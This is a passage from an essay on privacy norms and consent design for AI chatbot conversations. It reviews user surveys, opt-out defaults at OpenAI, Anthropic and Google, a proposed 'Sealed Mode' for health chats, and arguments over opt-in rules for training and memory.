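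*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested which details make a use of chats acceptable to users. In the study, 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their conversations, and rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose, whether the company had asked for consent, and four other details.

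Leaving users uninformed lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for their consent, and leaving in personal identifiers lowered it by 2. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, even when a hospital was compared with a big technology company. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care most about procedure. But these effects are small, and a scenario with consent, anonymization and no identifiers still scored only about 41. Telling people about the collection led to almost the same rating as asking for their consent, perhaps because the scenarios never specified whether they had agreed.

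The same participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (63 out of 100), but not to improve their social media (33 or less). That is a good reason to ask users about each use separately.

### What users understand

The widely repeated figure that 76% of users lack a basic understanding of the privacy risks comes from *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), in which Ive, Yadav and colleagues studied 41 people, mostly students and staff at a British university. Christakis mistakenly credits it in one passage to a survey of 211 British users. The closest match in the study's main results is that 76% of participants took at most one step to protect themselves when chatting, which measures behaviour more than understanding.

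The larger survey, *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence. It recruited British users of AI assistants without mentioning privacy. Only 61 of the 211 knew they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so. The survey then showed everyone a training switch and asked what turning it off would do. Just over half (54%) correctly said the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the switch did nothing. More than a third might therefore leave training on in the false belief that they could undo it later.

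In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% were unaware or unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats.

It is less clear how much people mind their conversations being used for training. In the British survey, 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about training, the lowest level of concern for any of the ten practices and risks that Malki and colleagues described. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with training. The two surveys differ in country, date and questions, and DuckDuckGo profits from such discomfort. Neither survey asked people to picture their most private conversation.

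### How current choices fall short

In 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up to ask existing users to let it train on their chats. The pop-up had a large Accept button, with the training switch in smaller print and already turned on. Someone who clicked Accept to get back to writing a letter agreed to training, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic also emailed users about the change, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. New users see the choice while they set up an account, and Christakis counts this among the more visible opt-outs he examined.

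OpenAI labels its switch for training on users' chats "Improve the model for everyone". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King's team at Stanford, argues that this wording plays on guilt, since refusing seems to let other people down. "Allow OpenAI to train on my chats" would describe the same switch without the appeal to guilt.

Google's "Keep Activity" setting combines two choices that users may want to make separately. As of February 2026, turning it off kept new chats out of training, but it also stopped Gemini from saving them beyond a short period. If the woman in the example wanted to reread her letter a month later, she had to accept that the chat might be used for training. Anthropic's switch likewise controls both training and how long the company stores a chat.

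Some opt-outs have exceptions that are easy to miss. At OpenAI and at xAI, which makes Grok, rating a reply can override an opt-out. xAI explains this on a help page but not beside the switch. At Anthropic, reopening an old chat puts it under the user's current training setting. Anthropic didn't train on ordinary chats before the 2025 change. A woman who described her miscarriage to Claude before then could make the description available for training by reopening the chat to reread it.

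### How much wording and timing matter

Experiments on older technology show that small changes in design can change people's answers a lot. In 2002 Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about others. When an empty box read "Notify me about more health surveys", 48% agreed by ticking it, compared with 96% who agreed by leaving it empty when it read "Do NOT notify me".

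In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues tested cookie notices on 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20. So a company can't use the share of users who leave training on to measure what users want, because that share would be different with a different screen.

The timing of consent matters too. In 2013 Adjerid and colleagues found that a privacy notice had much less effect on what people disclosed if they waited 15 seconds between reading it and answering questions. Someone who agreed to a company's terms when she opened an account may type the sertraline message a year later.

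A warning that appears just before sending avoids that delay. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested such a warning in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the second of two sessions, a panel appeared before a message was sent, with a warning, a tool for anonymizing the text, shortcuts to privacy settings and a button to send anyway. Participants became more cautious, but the study was small. Because everyone saw the panel second, practice or the researchers' privacy questions may explain part of the change.

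Conversation itself also leads people to disclose more. Ive and colleagues had their 41 participants answer ten questions on a form and ten from a chatbot, about different everyday topics. On a scale where 20 means the most detail, participants' answers averaged 15 with the chatbot and 12 on the form. The participants knew that the researchers would keep the data private, and even those with some expertise in privacy relaxed. Someone who decides in advance how much to tell an assistant may underestimate what she will say.

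### Where an ordinary setting fails

Distress makes it difficult to choose carefully. Someone who writes in the middle of the night that she can't stop crying is in no state to weigh a five-year storage period, and a consent question might stop her from writing at all. A company could answer her, keep the conversation out of memory and training for now, and ask her later, though the question could still hurt by reminding her of that night.

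*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for their mental health, found that participants could protect themselves only as far as companies' options allowed, however much they knew. One participant used Claude for these conversations partly because of Anthropic's privacy protections. Anthropic earned some of its reputation for privacy when it did not train on consumer chats, so a user who relies on that reputation now also needs to check the training setting.

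No setting gives the other people in a user's story a chance to consent. The woman's partner had no say when she typed "my miscarriage", and a friend whose affair or addiction someone describes to an assistant may never find out. Voice modes can also pick up other people in the room, and Google advises users of Gemini's live mode to ask permission before recording others. Nobody could realistically ask permission for every typed message that mentions someone else. A company could use facts about other people to write the reply and then keep those facts out of memory and training. That would make the assistant less useful to users such as carers, who need it to remember that their father has dementia.

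Children cannot legally consent to AI companies collecting their data or training on it, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It reports that, as of October 2025, Google planned to train on teenagers' data if they opted in, Microsoft collected data from under-18s but did not build language models with it, and Anthropic barred under-18s without verifying their age. Asking a parent to consent instead may reveal what the teenager wants to hide, such as a pregnancy or being gay. A company can avoid the problem by not training on minors' chats, but it then has to work out who is a minor, which may mean collecting identity documents or guessing age from conversations.

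People also change their minds. A user can delete a saved memory a year later, but she can't remove her conversation from a model already trained on it. A company could reduce the problem by waiting, say, three months before using a chat for training, and reminding the user before the period ends. But it would have to keep some chats longer, and stored chats can be stolen or obtained by court order.

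### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the user has to do | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| One account-wide switch | Find it and set it once | Memory or history, if the switch also controls them |
| Separate switches for memory and training | Answer two questions once | Very little |
| A question when she discloses something | Answer it each time | Her train of thought |
| A notice of each saved memory | Read it, and delete the memory if she objects | Very little |
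| A temporary chat | Decide before she starts typing | The chat history, and later help that depends on it |
| Sealed Mode | Choose a protected area for the conversation | Help elsewhere that depends on what she said there |

Separate switches for memory and training are the easiest improvement, because users make only one more decision and the assistant stays as useful as before. Christakis would also separate product analytics and safety checks from training, while keeping the choices few and clearly named. But a single choice about memory still covers both a penicillin allergy and a miscarriage, and the user makes it before she knows what she will confide.

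Asking for consent at the moment of disclosure solves the timing problem but depends on software that recognises disclosures. If someone sends 200 messages a month, 10 of them sensitive, a filter that catches 98% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would trigger about 14 consent questions, 4 of them by mistake. With the error rates of Mollaeefar and colleagues' detector, there would be about 34 questions, 27 of them by mistake. Most people would soon click whatever closed the prompt.

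A company doesn't need a user's answer about memory and training before the assistant replies, since both can wait. It could ask once, when the conversation ends, whether to remember what she said about her health and whether to train on the chat, and do neither if she ignores the question. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that disclosures in long conversations cluster towards the end, which is another reason to ask late. A user who closes the app without answering would lose the benefit of memory, so the assistant might have to ask again when she returns.

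A notice of each saved memory interrupts her less. It comes after the fact, so it isn't consent, but it lets her correct a mistake while she still remembers the conversation. These notices suit a system that saves one fact at a time. Zaman and Hoque describe a ChatGPT process called "dreaming", which builds memory in the background from many conversations. That process may have no single moment to announce, and people who expect a health disclosure to stay in one thread won't know to look for it elsewhere. A periodic summary of changes to memory would suit it better.

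A temporary chat works only if the user knows in advance that the conversation will include private information, and it leaves the assistant without facts it may need later.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" meant to offer privacy without that loss of continuity. It would be a clearly labelled part of the assistant, perhaps called "Health & Wellbeing". The company would not train on conversations there, apart from narrow safety exceptions. It would show no ads there and could not use those conversations to choose ads elsewhere. With the user's permission, the assistant could keep a profile of her conditions, medicines and allergies, for use only inside the sealed area. The company would delete conversations quickly. Its staff would not read them in routine quality checks and could open one only under defined emergency rules, with a log for independent reviewers to inspect.

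Encryption and secure hardware would make these protections less dependent on the company's word. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites two services already in use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests on servers designed to be unable to keep the data or show it to Apple, and Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. Both show that a company can run a model on text its staff can't read. They are less helpful as examples of continuity, because they discard each request. A lasting health profile would need encrypted storage, and if only the user's phone held the key, losing the phone could mean losing the profile.

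The proposal's greatest weakness is that people have to enter the sealed area. When OpenAI offered a separate health space, more than 70% of its users' health conversations still took place outside it. A December 2025 survey by the digital health firm Rock Health, reported in Particle.news' *One in Three Americans Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*, similarly found that about three-quarters of people who seek health information from chatbots use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Those assistants could include a sealed area, but OpenAI's experience suggests that most people wouldn't go there for a question that came up while they were doing something else.

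Christakis suggests that the assistant answer only health questions in Sealed Mode, and refuse or redirect the rest, to stop people from using the mode to hide harmful activity. This makes the problem worse, because a letter asking a manager for Fridays off is not a health question. The assistant might send the woman back to an ordinary chat, where she would type the same sentence about the miscarriage.

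Separating the health profile also makes it less useful, because the assistant couldn't use it for safety warnings in ordinary chats. The company would also learn less about its own mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found dangerous advice by analysing donated chats, and in a well-sealed system the company could find the same faults only in conversations that users chose to share.

A better version would let users add protection during a conversation. When the woman mentions the miscarriage, the assistant could write the letter and offer to seal the whole chat, including what she had already typed. She could also allow a few facts, such as medicines and allergies, to reach her other chats for safety warnings only. This would again require software that recognises disclosures, but a mistake would do little harm. If the software wrongly sealed a chat about pasta, the company would lose one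 training example and the user would lose one memory, which she could restore.

### Who should have to act?

Most people leave settings as they find them, so much of the disagreement is about what a company may infer when a user changes nothing. The most permissive view is that companies should decide for themselves within the law. The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows which design works, and companies learn by trying. OpenAI had to build a separate health space to discover that most health conversations happened outside it. A regulator that had required such spaces in January 2026 might have been stuck with them. Companies also compete on privacy, as Apple does by not training on users' private data, and Christakis argues that trust could become a lasting commercial advantage.

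However, competition can protect only people who know what they are choosing, and half of DuckDuckGo's respondents didn't know about training by default. All six American developers that King's team examined had adopted this default, which would be surprising if users were comparing developers on it.

Others would train on chats by default, but filter them and make opting out easy. They can cite the large majority of British users who were barely concerned about training. They can also argue that models learn to help people in distress from those people's chats, which few of them would think to volunteer. If a detail mentioned once is as unlikely to be extracted as the evidence suggests, each person takes a small risk for a benefit that many share. But this position depends on filters that miss much of what is sensitive and on opt-outs that few people know about. A company that believes its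 users don't mind could check by asking a random sample, with no preselected answer.

King's team would require people to opt in before a company trains on their chats, and would have the company filter out personal information by default. An opt-in rule is simple and doesn't depend on software recognising sensitive disclosures such as a miscarriage. It wouldn't necessarily leave companies short of data either. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026, according to Christakis, so if only 1% agreed, OpenAI would have conversations from 8 million people. They would not be typical users, just as people who donate their chats for research are not.

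The same rule is harder to defend for memory. An extra step would burden people such as the slow typists Taheri and colleagues interviewed. Memory mainly serves the person who disclosed the fact, so there is less reason to suspect the company's motives in offering it. She can also reverse the decision.

The remaining option is to protect sensitive disclosures by default and apply looser rules to ordinary chats, roughly as Claude's memory already does. The strongest argument for this approach is that it protects people who never make a choice, including a teenager, someone in crisis and a partner who doesn't know the conversation took place. Users would also get fewer consent requests than if they had to opt in to everything, because the company would only need to ask about chats it wants to treat less strictly.

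To apply stricter rules to sensitive disclosures, the company would have to look for them. A label such as "mentions pregnancy loss" is itself health information, so the company would have to restrict or delete the labels too. Users who want their allergies remembered would have to say so, and any disclosure the software missed would fall under the looser rules without anyone noticing.
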